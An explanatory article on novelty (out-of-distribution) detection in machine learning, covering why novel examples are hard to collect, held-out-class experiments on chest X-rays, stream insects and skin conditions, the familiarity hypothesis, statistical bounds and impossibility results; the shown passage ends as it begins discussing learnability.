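# Why data for novelty detection are hard to collect in open-world systems

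## What a novelty detector does and why its data are hard to collect

A novelty detector is the part of a machine-learning system that raises an alarm when an input is of a kind absent from the training data. It is meant to keep the rest of the system from treating something new as something it already handles. Researchers usually call such inputs out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that they come from a different probability distribution than the training data. A plainer name is "novel input", and an input of a kind that the training data cover is a "familiar input".

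COVID-19 was a novel input for every chest X-ray reader in use when the pandemic began. In *Deep learning for distinguishing normal versus abnormal chest radiographs*, Nabulsi, Sellergren and colleagues (2021) describe a program they trained at Google Health to sort normal X-rays from abnormal ones. They trained it on 250,066 images from hospitals in five Indian cities. The images came from visits between November 2010 and January 2018, so none could show COVID-19. Two years later, doctors were X-raying patients with the disease and wanted the same kind of reading.

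Most machine-learning models are built on the assumption that the data they receive after release come from the same distribution as their training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-world assumption. A program that must assign every X-ray to one of a fixed list of findings has this assumption built in, because it cannot answer "something else". In an open world, new kinds of object, event and behaviour keep appearing. *AI in Open Worlds* (Thomas Dietterich, 2024) gives COVID-19 in chest X-rays as one example. Another is the Onewheel, a self-balancing electric board with a single wheel, which a driverless car might encounter.

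Both examples fall within the system's operational domain, the stated set of conditions (places, weather, speeds, users) in which designers mean it to work. A COVID-19 patient's chest meets every condition, and so does a Onewheel rider on a dry street at noon. By contrast, *A knee cannot have lung disease* (2022) describes an input from outside the domain, an X-ray of a knee in which a classifier trained only on chest X-rays will report lung disease. Designers can prepare for the knee because they wrote the domain down and a knee is plainly not in it.

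A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, centres its discussion of open worlds on this case in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). The committee writes that a system in an open world will meet novel objects, vehicles or diseases even inside its operational domain. (The National Academies summary confusingly defines that domain as "the domain covered by training data", which would leave no room for anything novel inside it.) Dietterich sat on the committee (Frueh 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*), so his talk and the committee's text are not independent opinions.

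### A score and a threshold

A detector has two parts. One is a score of how unfamiliar an input looks, and the other is a threshold above which the alarm goes off. The simplest score in Dietterich's talk is the distance from the new input *x* to the nearest example in the training data *D*:

$$A(x) = \min_{x_i \in D} d(x, x_i)$$

For images, the distance *d* usually compares features, which are numbers that a neural network computes from a picture, rather than raw pixels. Some researchers, including Yang and colleagues, reverse the scale so that a low score means unfamiliar, but this makes no substantive difference.

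Nearly every evaluation uses two measures. One is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a random novel input gets a higher score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. For example, three familiar inputs might score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two novel inputs 0.3 and 0.9. The novel input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one novel and one familiar input. The exception is the pair with scores of 0.3 and 0.4, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

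The AUROC calculation uses no threshold, which is convenient for comparing methods but unhelpful for anyone who has to run one. FPR95 does use a threshold. It is the share of novel inputs that pass as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs. (FPR stands for "false positive rate", and the name confuses people because it counts the familiar inputs as the positives.) With only three familiar inputs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all three, so the threshold sits just above 0.4. The novel input at 0.3 falls below the threshold and passes as familiar, while the one at 0.9 is caught. The detector therefore misses half of the novel inputs, an FPR95 of 50%, although the same five scores give an AUROC of 0.83.

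A detector that accepts 95% of familiar inputs raises a false alarm on the other 5%. A car that scored ten camera frames a second and treated every alarm as real would respond to a false one every two seconds, on average, on an ordinary road. Designers therefore tend to want a higher threshold than the benchmark uses, but the detector then misses more novelties.

### Where novel examples come in

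Developers can use novel examples to train the score, set the threshold, or estimate how often the detector errs. A project may need them for one of these tasks but not another, so it helps to consider each task separately.

A novelty detector can be trained without novel examples, because a distance score needs only familiar data to measure from. *COVID-19-CT-CXR* trained a one-class classifier, a model of a single category, on 37,829 chest X-rays without COVID-19 and tested it on 184 images with the disease and 184 without. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.828. The COVID-19 images came from the biomedical literature and the others from an existing hospital dataset, so part of that score may reflect differences in how the two sets of images were produced.

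In *CheXseen*, Shi, Malhi and colleagues (2021) left six diseases, including pneumothorax and fracture, out of the training of an X-ray classifier. They found that it tended to label images showing only those diseases "no disease". To catch such images, they trained a second classifier on the first one's internal features, using 200 X-ray studies with labels for the six diseases. It scored about 0.87. But the second classifier had learned from examples of the six diseases, so its score doesn't show how well it would detect a disease that neither classifier had been trained on.

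A designer can set a detector's threshold from familiar data alone by choosing a tolerable rate of false alarms, but this doesn't let them choose the share of novelties caught. To choose that share, they need examples of novelties. Nabulsi and colleagues took this second approach. For each clinical setting, they drew 200 images at random and picked a threshold that would catch 95% of the positive cases among them. In the COVID-19 setting, those images came from a hospital that was already treating COVID-19 patients in March 2020. The training data contained no COVID-19 cases, but the threshold data did, so they could not have set that threshold in 2018, before the disease appeared.

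On the remaining images from the same hospital, the program flagged 97% of the patients with COVID-19 but also 94% of all patients, so the threshold was not very useful either.

A novelty detector has two error rates. Familiar inputs are enough to estimate how often it raises a false alarm, but estimating how often it misses a novelty requires examples of novelties, however well its score is designed.

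Strictly speaking, the Google Health program detects abnormality rather than novelty. It should flag an ordinary pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) just as it should flag COVID-19, although effusions are not new. The program is still one of the better-documented cases of a trained system being applied to a disease that did not exist when hospitals collected its data.

### The paradox of collecting novelty

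The National Academies committee treats a learned component's training examples as its specification, in place of the written description that a conventional component has. The committee wants every learned component to have its own novelty detector, so someone must also specify data for the detector. Half of that task is easy, because the main component's data already provide examples of familiar inputs.

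For the other half, the committee writes that "the idea of collecting novel inputs is paradoxical". Anyone who collects novel inputs will usually want to train the main component to handle them properly, and after that training the inputs are familiar. For example, Apurv, Tian and Sherony (2021) wrote in *Detection of E-scooter Riders in Naturalistic Scenes* that they knew of no computer vision model for e-scooter riders, although e-scooters had spread through major cities and their riders behaved unlike other road users. So they built a dataset and a detector for them. E-scooter riders can no longer serve as novel inputs for testing any car trained on that dataset.

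The committee's word "usually" matters, because developers can collect novel inputs and leave them out of training. If a carmaker did this with pictures of e-scooters, it would get a better estimate of how its car copes with surprises, but the car would be worse at avoiding e-scooters. The carmaker could instead build two versions, test the one trained without e-scooters and release the one trained with them, but then the estimate would apply to the version it didn't release.

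The committee suggests that designers can work from dimensions of variability, the ways in which inputs can be expected to differ. For other vehicles, these might be height and width, colour, and speed. Engineers then collect or synthesise examples by varying inputs along each dimension, perhaps past the range in the training data. Nobody can list unforeseen things in advance, so this method relies instead on a list of the ways in which things differ, which designers can at least attempt.

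The examples this produces, and any others that engineers set aside, are stand-in novelties, used in place of real future ones. The committee thinks that with enough of them, engineers can draw a learning curve, which plots a component's accuracy against the amount of its training data. For a novelty detector, they would train on a few known novelties, then on more, each time measuring the error on held-out novelties, which played no part in training. Suppose the detector misses 32% of held-out novelties after training on 10 kinds, 16% after 20 and 8% after 40. Extending the curve gives a miss rate of 4% at 80 kinds. Engineers can also use the held-out examples to calibrate the detector's probabilities, so that about nine in ten of the inputs it rates 90% likely to be novel are novel.

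Note that the count here is of kinds. Ten thousand photographs of e-scooters are a large dataset and one novelty.

The projected 4% holds for more novelties of the same general sort as the first 40. To use it as a forecast for the road, engineers have to assume that the known novelties are a representative sample of future ones. The committee says that the validity of all these estimates depends on this representativeness assumption, and that nobody can test it before the system is deployed.

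Nabulsi and colleagues' results provide a rough retrospective test of whether a stand-in novelty predicts performance on a real one. Tuberculosis was the stand-in, because they had removed every known case from the training data, and COVID-19 was the real novelty. The program distinguished X-rays with tuberculosis from those without it with an AUROC of 0.95 on one dataset and 0.97 on another. For COVID-19, the scores were 0.68 and 0.65. A developer who had taken tuberculosis as representative of future diseases would have expected near-perfect detection of COVID-19, but the program's scores were closer to chance.

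That comparison understates the program's performance. Among the COVID-19-negative patients, 24.9% in one dataset and 31.5% in the other had some other abnormality on the X-ray, and the program was right to flag those. Many people with COVID-19 also have a normal X-ray, which no reader could flag. When tested only on separating abnormal images from normal ones, the program scored 0.86 on both COVID-19 datasets, against 0.91 to 0.93 on the tuberculosis ones. Some tuberculosis images may also have remained in the training data, since the researchers relied mostly on radiology reports to find and remove them. So the disease itself probably accounts for only part of the drop from 0.95 to 0.68. Much of the rest came from differences in the other patients being X-rayed in March 2020. A stand-in for a novelty can therefore mislead both because the real novelty differs from it and because the familiar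 inputs have changed.

Few researchers state the assumption, but *Deep-Precognitive Diagnosis* does. It presents a model for detecting new diseases and tests it on SARS, MERS and COVID-19, treating each as unseen. The paper's stated assumption is that a future pandemic might come from a novel coronavirus and, much like the earlier outbreaks, affect the lungs and be visible on a chest X-ray. This is reasonable, but all three test diseases fit the assumption, so the results don't show whether the model would detect a pandemic disease that left the lungs clear.

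Finding 3-7 of the National Academies report concerns the assumption that the main training data vary in every important way in which novel inputs will differ. This is related to, but different from, the assumption that the sample of novelties is representative. A network learns features for what varies in its training data, so if a new object differs only in a respect that never varied there, the novelty score can't reflect the difference. A Onewheel rider might then score close to a pedestrian. If the network does have the right features, the detector may work well, but engineers may still have the wrong error rate for it because they measured it on unrepresentative novelties. According to Finding 3-7, the assumption about the training data also can't be checked before deployment.

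The committee considers it more straightforward to detect when a system leaves its operational domain. Designers can try to "surround" the domain with examples of every way to leave it, such as fog, darkness or the wrong type of road, and can have independent teams draw up separate lists to find what each one missed. Independent teams would also help with novelty detection, but less. Two teams in 2018 might have caught each other's omissions of known lung diseases, but neither would have listed COVID-19.

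### Rare, costly and unforeseen

People give several reasons for the shortage of novelty data, and the reasons call for different remedies.

Some novelties are hard to collect only because they are rare. Rarity was an early motive for the field. In the 1990s, Lionel Tarassenko and colleagues applied novelty detection to mammograms, and others applied it to jet engines, because normal examples were plentiful and abnormal ones scarce. Christopher Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994) had a somewhat different motive. Bishop was monitoring the flow of oil in multiphase pipelines, which carry more than one fluid, and in the journal version he worried that nobody could show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. Inputs unlike the training data were one important way for it to go wrong, so he measured how novel each input was and compared that with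 how reliable the output was. This worry is closer to the open-world problem than a shortage of abnormal mammograms, which can be fixed by collecting for longer and from more hospitals.

Other novelties are well known but costly or dangerous to record. Shi and colleagues note that pneumomediastinum, air in the space between the lungs, is serious but missing from the commonly used chest X-ray databases. They attribute such gaps to the difficulty and cost of labelling every possible disease. Radiologists know what the condition looks like, so paying them to label it would close the gap. In driving, the obstacle is often danger, and the National Academies committee notes that engineers use simulation for rare and hazardous scenarios. Simulated data have their own errors, but the engineers at least know what to simulate.

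Dietterich's diagram distinguishes three universes. The modelled universe is whatever the system's features can represent, the known universe is whatever the designer knows of, and the possible universe extends beyond both, presumably without bound. Pneumomediastinum is in the known universe, and so by now is the Onewheel. Designers can move such things into the modelled universe with enough money, time and care. In 2018, COVID-19 was only in the possible universe, so nobody could have collected an X-ray showing it, whatever their budget.

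A larger budget still buys more varied familiar data and more kinds of stand-in, which may raise the odds that the next unforeseen thing differs from the familiar in a way the system can register. How much it raises them is unknown. The National Academies committee says in its research agenda that it can be hard to anticipate how novelty will enter the operational domain. It lists as open questions whether training on huge collections of unrelated images reduces the risk, and whether anyone can estimate how many kinds of object are missing from the training data.

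## Holding out known stream insects and skin diseases

Developers can simulate novelties by training a detector on some categories of a labelled dataset and testing whether it flags the others. Shi and colleagues did this with six chest diseases, and computer-vision researchers do it routinely. Dietterich came to the problem of novelty detection through a stream-insect classifier that did well on the kinds it had learned but was useless in the field.

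### Fifty-four taxa in a stream

The mix of insects in a stream shows which pollutants have been in the water. To measure that mix, biologists collect specimens with a kicknet, photograph them in a laboratory, identify each one to genus or species, and count them. Dietterich and colleagues at Oregon State University set out to automate the identification. Entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 taxa (species or broader groups), and a classifier trained on the photographs was right about 90% of the time. *A Representation Analysis of Image Anomaly Detection* (Dietterich, 2021) describes the 54 taxa as groups of interest to the US Environmental Protection Agency.

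A kicknet can also catch insects outside those 54 taxa. The United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insect and the world about 76,000, and a field sample may also contain leaves and trash. The classifier had to assign everything it was given to one of its 54 taxa, so it needed a novelty detector to screen out anything else first.

In 2011 a simple estimate put the equal error rate for novel classes at 20%. This means that at the threshold where the false alarm and miss rates are equal, a detector would reject one in five specimens from the 54 taxa and accept one in five from outside them.

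Suppose that half of a sample of 1,000 specimens belongs to the 54 taxa. The detector passes 400 of those on to the classifier, along with 100 that belong to none of the 54. If the classifier is still 90% accurate on the 400, it misidentifies 40 of them. With the 100 novel specimens, that makes 140 wrong entries in a count of 500, or 28%. Collecting more specimens wouldn't average out the errors. If a novel species resembled a pollution-sensitive one, the classifier would tend to count it as that species every time, and the stream would look cleaner than it was. A biologist could check the accepted specimens by hand, but the classifier was meant to save that work. Dietterich concluded that the classifier was unusable until somebody dealt with the novel classes.

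Most of these insects were novel only to the classifier. Entomologists could in principle have collected the rest of the American species, but collecting 100 specimens of each of 1,200 species would mean collecting 120,000 specimens.

### Open-set recognition and the held-out-class protocol

Researchers call the general form of this problem open-set recognition. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, credit a 2013 paper by Walter Scheirer and colleagues with formally defining it. A system trains on labelled examples from known classes *C*, but in testing it also receives examples from unseen classes *U*. An ordinary classifier only picks a class from *C* for each input, while an open-set system must also determine whether the input belongs to any class in *C* at all.

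Switching to deep networks didn't solve the problem. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015), Abhijit Bendale and Terrance Boult tried rejecting an image when the network gave every class a low probability. This helped somewhat, but it didn't catch "fooling images", which the network labels confidently even though they look like nothing in particular to a person.

Researchers measure progress with the held-out-class protocol. They divide the classes of an existing dataset into known and novel, train on the known ones only, and test on a mixture of both. CIFAR-10, for example, contains small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Researchers usually train on six of these classes and treat the other four as novel. Because some classes are harder to tell apart than others, they repeat the test with different divisions, commonly five, and average the AUROCs.

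Because the protocol takes known and novel photographs from the same collection, a detector can't succeed by picking up a difference in cameras or image processing. Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, suspects that such differences may make novelties from another dataset easier to detect, but notes that nobody had compared the two setups systematically. The protocol's disadvantage, as with the carmaker's e-scooters, is that the tested classifier knows fewer classes than the one anyone would release.

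### Six scores on 20 hidden classes

Garrepalli, then at Oregon State, applied the protocol to CIFAR-100, treating 80 of its 100 classes as known and the other 20 as novel. The experiment compared several ways of using a trained network to score how unfamiliar an image is.

A classifying network first turns an image into a list of features, $z_1, z_2, \ldots$, and then computes one number for each class *k*, called a logit, as a weighted sum of the features:

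$$\ell_k = \sum_j w_{jk}\, z_j$$

A softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_m e^{\ell_m}}$$

Maximum-logit scoring takes the largest logit $\ell_k$ and treats a low value as a sign of novelty. Maximum-softmax scoring does the same with the largest probability. The two can disagree because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. With three classes, an image with logits of 10, 4 and 4 and another with logits of 7, 1 and 1 both get a top probability of 0.995, even though the second has a clearly lower maximum logit.

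The experiment also included two standard outlier detectors, which work on the features rather than the logits. An isolation forest splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate a point from the others, on the theory that outliers separate quickly. The local outlier factor compares a point's distance to its neighbours with those neighbours' distances to their own. Garrepalli chose them because of a benchmarking study on data with few, meaningful features, in which the isolation forest came first. Dietterich's talk charts the results:

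| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.72 |
| Entropy (spread) of the class probabilities | 0.68 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.67 |
| Maximum probability from separate yes/no outputs for each class | 0.63 |
| Isolation forest | 0.51 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.44 |

The two outlier detectors did no better than guessing. The local outlier factor did a little worse than guessing, rating novel images as slightly more familiar than known ones.

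This seems odd, since outlier detection works well elsewhere. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) gives the example of Ronald Fisher's measurements of three species of iris. If a detector is trained only on *versicolor* and *virginica*, *setosa* flowers are obvious outliers because their petals are much shorter. But a person chose to measure petals, whereas a network learns its own features in order to tell the known classes apart. Garrepalli points out that choosing among *k* classes takes only $\lceil \log_2 k \rceil$ bits of information, which is seven bits for 80 classes. Training tends to remove the rest, including whatever would have distinguished a class absent from the training data. The National Academies committee calls deep learning systems "lazy" in this sense.

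Garrepalli also proposed a way to find out whether poor detection comes from the features or the score. The method trains an "oracle", a detector that gets labelled examples of the novel classes but uses only the features that the classifier learned without them. If the oracle does badly, the features need improving, and if it does well, the score does. Garrepalli found room for improvement in both. The oracle is useful only for diagnosis, because nobody could train one on novel classes that have not yet appeared.

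### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six classes of CIFAR-10 and plotted the features of images from all ten. The six known classes had moved outward into separate clusters, while most images from the four novel classes stayed near the centre. These novel images were inliers, which largely explains why outlier detectors missed them. The result is also hard to reconcile with Scheirer's remark in *Open Issues in Open World Learning* (2024) that known and novel data are typically far apart in a feature space.

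Images near the centre activate fewer features. On CIFAR-10, an image of a known class pushed about ten features above an activation level of 1, while an image of a novel class pushed only about six. From this and similar evidence, Dietterich and Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis, which holds that maximum-logit scoring works mainly because familiar features are absent from a novel image, rather than because the network detects anything new. In Dietterich's illustration, a network that has never learned elephants flags one because the elephant's head fails to activate the features the network has learned, not because of the trunk and tusks.

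The hypothesis holds only if the missing features belong to the object, not the background. To test this, Dietterich and Guyer trained a classifier on eight classes, including dogs, birds and trains, from PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs in which people have outlined each object. Seven other classes, including cats, cars and sofas, served as novel. The researchers made copies of the known-class photographs with only the object blurred. Any feature whose activation changed between the original and the copy had to depend at least partly on the object.

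They could then work out which features were responsible for the maximum logit of each of 857 novel photographs. The lowest maximum logit was about 7.5 below that of a typical known image. About 6.2 of this difference came from features that a known object normally activates and that count in favour of its class, and another 1.1 came from features that normally stay low for that object and count against its class. All other object features contributed about 0.2. Across the 857 photographs, the features that a known object normally activates accounted for virtually all the variation in the novelty score.

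In the photographs hardest to detect, the contribution of those features changed sign because the novel object activated them more strongly than a typical known object does. A held-out cat, for example, may well activate many of the features a network has learned from dogs.

The hypothesis also predicts that maximum-logit scoring should beat the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the average of the nearest known class. That distance gives weight to every feature, including those irrelevant to the class. Maximum-logit scoring did better on all five of Dietterich and Guyer's test sets, by 0.883 to 0.597 on CIFAR-10 and by 0.732 to 0.515 on the hardest set. This is fairly strong evidence for the hypothesis, although a distance score can fail for other reasons, such as too few examples to estimate the averages and spreads.

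The familiarity hypothesis also predicts that hiding part of a familiar object will cause false alarms. Blurring the known objects in the PASCAL photographs lowered the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54. Almost any score that depends on the object would get worse under this test, so the result is only weak evidence for the familiarity hypothesis over other explanations. It does show a practical risk, since a detector may mistake a dog half hidden by a fence for a new kind of animal.

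Their last prediction was that training on more classes would improve novelty detection. They picked 10 known and 10 novel classes from CIFAR-100, then trained one network on the 10 known classes and another on those plus the remaining 80. They computed the maximum logit over only the 10 known classes. Adding the 80 classes raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886. This is probably the paper's most useful result for anyone short of novelty data, because it requires no examples of the novelty, only more ordinary classes. However, the 80 extra classes came from the same collection as the 10 novel ones and probably varied in similar ways.

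Even with the extra classes, novel images activated fewer features than known ones. Dietterich and Guyer compare this with a 1970 experiment in which Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper raised kittens among only vertical or only horizontal stripes, which left them virtually blind to contours that ran the other way.

If a network detects novelty by what is missing, it shouldn't notice something new added to a familiar object. In Dietterich's example of an elephant with wings, everything that identifies an elephant is still there, so the elephant logit should stay high. The network should also miss a novel object photographed next to a familiar one, and Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the separate objects first and scoring each by itself. Both failures are predictions rather than results. The PASCAL experiment couldn't test the effect of neighbouring objects because Dietterich and Guyer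 had removed every photograph with more than one object.

### Whether a better classifier is enough

Vaze and colleagues, whose work prompted Dietterich and Guyer to study maximum-logit scoring, draw a more hopeful conclusion. They found that networks that were more accurate on known classes also tended to be better at detecting novel ones, although one might expect specialising in the known classes to make them worse at it. Across the standard benchmarks, the correlation between accuracy on known classes and AUROC on novel ones was 0.95.

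Vaze and colleagues improved an ordinary classifier with longer training, more varied alterations of the training images and other standard techniques, and scored novelty by its maximum logit. The AUROC rose from a previously reported 0.677 to 0.936 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.577 to 0.830 on TinyImageNet, where 20 classes are known and 180 are novel. The improved classifier beat the best specialised methods on four of six benchmarks. When they applied the same training improvements to a leading specialised method, its average AUROC differed from the improved classifier's by only 0.03 percentage points.

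They explain this by calibration, which is how closely a network's confidence matches how often it is right. More accurate networks should tend to be better calibrated, so low confidence becomes a more reliable sign that an image belongs to none of the known classes. The paper's subtitle is a question, whether a good closed-set classifier is all you need, and they conclude only that they have insufficient evidence to say no.

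The familiarity hypothesis is compatible with all of this. A better classifier has more and sharper features for its known classes, so a novel object can leave more of them inactive. The disagreement is about how far this can improve detection. Dietterich concludes in his talk that detecting novelty itself requires distances or a model of how features occur together, because a better elephant classifier will still ignore an elephant's wings. The correlation can't resolve this disagreement because Vaze and colleagues measured it on whole held-out classes, which lack familiar features as well as having new ones.

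Their own harder tests show that performance falls when novel classes resemble known ones. In a set of bird photographs, they used 312 labelled attributes, such as bill shape and breast colour, to sort the held-out species by similarity to the known ones. The improved classifier scored 0.883 on the easy species and 0.793 on the harder, more similar ones. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, choosing 1,000 novel classes close to the known ones instead of 1,000 distant ones lowered performance by 5 to 6 percentage points. Going from 1,000 randomly chosen novel classes to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.6 points. In these tests, the similarity of novel classes to known ones mattered much more than their number. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for a network's tendency to mistake similar novel classes for known ones with high confidence.

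If familiar and novel scores both follow bell curves of the same width, the stream insect detector's equal error rate of 20% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.88, the same as the improved classifier's score on the easy birds. A detector that Dietterich called unusable can therefore have an AUROC that looks good on a benchmark. The unlisted insects in a kicknet are also likely to include close relatives of the listed ones.

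### Rare skin conditions as stand-ins

In medicine, developers often have a few examples each of many rare diseases. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Roy, Ren and colleagues at Google (2021) asked whether a detector can learn from some rare conditions to flag others. They used 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. Each case had up to six photographs, taken by medical assistants with consumer cameras, and a diagnosis that combined several dermatologists' opinions.

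The 26 conditions with at least 100 cases each were the known classes. The other 199, some with a single case, were too rare for a classifier to learn individually, but together they made up 3,130 cases, more than a fifth of the total.

Roy and colleagues divided the rare conditions into three groups with no condition in common:

| Use | Rare conditions | Cases of them | Cases of the 26 common conditions |
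|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 68 | 1,111 | 8,854 |
| Validation | 66 | 1,082 | 1,251 |
| Test | 65 | 937 | 1,192 |

Roy and colleagues trained the detector on 68 conditions, used 66 validation conditions to adjust settings and decide when to stop training, and kept 65 test conditions for the final measurement. An ordinary split would have put cases of the same condition in all three groups, so the test would have measured recognition of rare diseases rather than detection of unseen ones. Scheirer recommends the same separation between the novelties used for debugging and those used for testing. Roy and colleagues also kept each patient in only one group and balanced the groups by skin type and by how dangerous the conditions were.

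#### The hierarchical outlier loss

The simplest way to use rare cases in training is to add one more class, "other", and put them all in it. The trouble is that the 68 conditions have little in common except being rare. Roy and colleagues instead gave each its own output, making 94 outputs with the 26 common conditions. The novelty score is the total probability that the network assigns to the 68 rare ones:

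$$p(\text{out} \mid x) = \sum_{c \,\in\, \text{68 rare}} p(c \mid x)$$

Training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{fine}} + \lambda L_{\text{coarse}}$$

The fine part penalises a low probability for the correct condition, and the coarse part penalises a low total for the correct side, common or rare. Suppose the network gives a rare case a probability of 0.3 for its actual condition, 0.4 for the other rare conditions and 0.3 for the common ones. The fine loss is $-\ln 0.3 \approx 1.20$. The coarse loss is only $-\ln 0.7 \approx 0.36$, because the probabilities for the rare conditions add up to 0.7. With λ at 0.1, the total is about 1.24.

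The network has no output for an unseen condition, so no single probability needs to be high. The hope is that the network spreads its probability over several rare conditions and the sum is large.

It worked to a degree. The table gives results on the 65 test conditions, with averages over five training runs except in the last row:

| Method | AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy on common conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
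| Mahalanobis distance, no rare cases in training | 0.681 | 90.4% | 69.1% |
| Maximum softmax, no rare cases in training | 0.721 | 81.3% | 69.1% |
| One "other" class | 0.756 | 72.3% | 72.8% |
| 68 separate rare classes, λ = 0 | 0.783 | 72.9% | 75.6% |
| Hierarchical loss, λ = 0.1 | 0.794 | 65.9% | 74.0% |
| Ensemble of five networks with the hierarchical loss | 0.830 | 61.4% | 76.3% |

Separating the rare conditions accounts for more of the gain in AUROC than the coarse loss does, though the coarse loss brought down the FPR95. Its weight has to be small. At λ = 1 the AUROC was 0.713, below a network that had no rare cases at all, and accuracy on the common conditions dropped to 50.5%. (Roy and colleagues report this comparison on the test conditions, so their choice of 0.1 may not have been fully independent of them.)

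With an FPR95 of 61.4%, even the ensemble classifies about three in five cases of an unseen condition as familiar. It did better on the most dangerous conditions, with an AUROC of 0.892, but the test set had only 64 such cases.

#### A learning curve in kinds

Roy and colleagues also varied how many rare conditions the detector learned from. This is close to the learning curve that the National Academies committee recommends, with AUROC in place of the miss rate:

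| Rare conditions in training | Cases of them | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.721 |
| 17 | 230 | 0.731 |
| 34 | 483 | 0.774 |
| 51 | 768 | 0.787 |
| 68 | 1,111 | 0.794 |

They see no plateau and suggest that more conditions might help. However, the last two steps added 0.013 and 0.007, and results varied between runs by about 0.010, so the curve may already be levelling off. The numbers of conditions and cases also rose together, so the effect of variety can't be separated from the effect of quantity.

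Learning from 68 rare skin conditions improved detection of 65 others. Scheirer argues in a talk that known data provide no basis for generalising to novel data, which looks too strong as a general statement given this result. But the images all came from the same clinics and cameras, and doctors had already diagnosed every condition. The curve shows generalisation within this pool, and a condition from outside it might behave differently.

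Roy and colleagues removed every case with more than one condition. This excludes patients who have both ordinary eczema and something unfamiliar, and the familiarity hypothesis predicts that detectors will struggle with these patients. However, Roy and colleagues point out that their test may underestimate performance in use, because a deployed system would also encounter the rare conditions it had trained on.

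### Counting kinds rather than images

The test set contains 937 cases of 65 unseen conditions. Cases of the same condition resemble each other, so a detector that misses one will probably miss others. The cases are therefore not independent trials, and the sample size for estimating how well the detector will do on the next unseen condition is 65.

A best case shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that a condition counts as missed if the detector accepts more than half of its cases, and that the detector misses none of the 65. (Roy and colleagues don't report such a count, and with an AUROC of 0.83 a perfect record is unlikely.) Let *p* be the true share of conditions in the pool that the detector would miss. If the 65 are a random sample, the probability of finding no missed condition among them is $(1-p)^{65}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls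 to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{65} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/65} \approx 0.045$$

Statisticians often use the shortcut 3/*n*, which works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. It gives 3/65, or 4.6%. So even a detector that missed none of the 65 conditions might miss up to about one unseen condition in 22. One miss would raise the bound to about 7%.

Counting cases instead of conditions would give a bound of 3/937, or 0.3%, about 14 times tighter than the data support. Photographing more patients with the same 65 conditions would tighten this false bound further without changing the correct one. To lower the correct bound to 1%, developers would need about 300 held-out conditions with none missed. The dataset has only 199 rare conditions, and holding out all of them would leave none for training or validation.

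The bound also applies to the share of conditions, not patients. If one missed condition is much more common than the others, the detector will fail far more than 4.6% of patients.

More importantly, the calculation treats the next unseen condition as another random draw from the pool that supplied the 65. This assumption is reasonable for a rare condition that eventually turns up at one of the same 17 sites. It is less reasonable for a condition found mainly in another part of the world, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for a disease that didn't exist when the clinics took their photographs. Holding out more known conditions can't fix this, which is one reason to look for guarantees based on unlabelled data from the place where the system will be used.

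## What can be proved about detecting inputs never seen before

No novelty detector can catch every kind of novelty, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let $s(x)$ be any score, with higher values for less familiar inputs, and let *t* be the threshold. The detector accepts every input in the set

$$A = \{x : s(x) \le t\}$$

Unless *A* contains nothing but familiar inputs, it has room for a distribution *Q* made up entirely of novel ones. The detector misses everything drawn from *Q*:

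$$\Pr_{x \sim Q}\big(s(x) > t\big) = 0$$

Lowering the threshold shrinks *A*, the set of inputs that don't trigger the alarm, but *A* must still contain most familiar inputs or the alarm will go off constantly. Switching to a different score changes which novel inputs the detector would miss, but it would still miss some.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove a stronger result, in which the detector fails at every threshold. They construct a *Q* whose inputs differ from familiar ones but have exactly the same distribution of scores. At any threshold, the detector then flags inputs from *Q* exactly as often as familiar ones, so the AUROC is 0.5. The proof mainly requires that different inputs can share a score, which is true of almost any practical score because it reduces a whole image to one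 number. If an insect detector scored only body length, it would do no better than chance on a new species with the same distribution of lengths as the known ones.

The proof holds even when the score uses the exact distribution of familiar inputs, so more familiar data wouldn't help. A designer has to assume something about which novelties matter.

Some of the distributions in the proof contain only familiar images, though. Suppose the score is the true probability of each familiar image, and four images are equally probable. One possible *Q* shows only one of the four. The score can't distinguish *Q* from the familiar distribution, but the image isn't new. Novel inputs that could never have come from the familiar distribution have zero probability under it, so a score based on true probabilities would separate them perfectly.

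The true probabilities of photographs are unknown, and generative models' estimates of them can be badly wrong. Models trained on CIFAR-10, which contains pictures of animals and vehicles, have assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own pictures. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to estimation error and show that a very small error can be enough to cause it.

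### Conditions under which a detector can learn

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) work out which assumptions are sufficient for detection to be learnable in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extension of their 2022 conference paper, *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar data, gets as close as desired to the best detector in its class as the data grow. The rate of improvement must hold for every pair of familiar and novel distributions that the designer considers possible.

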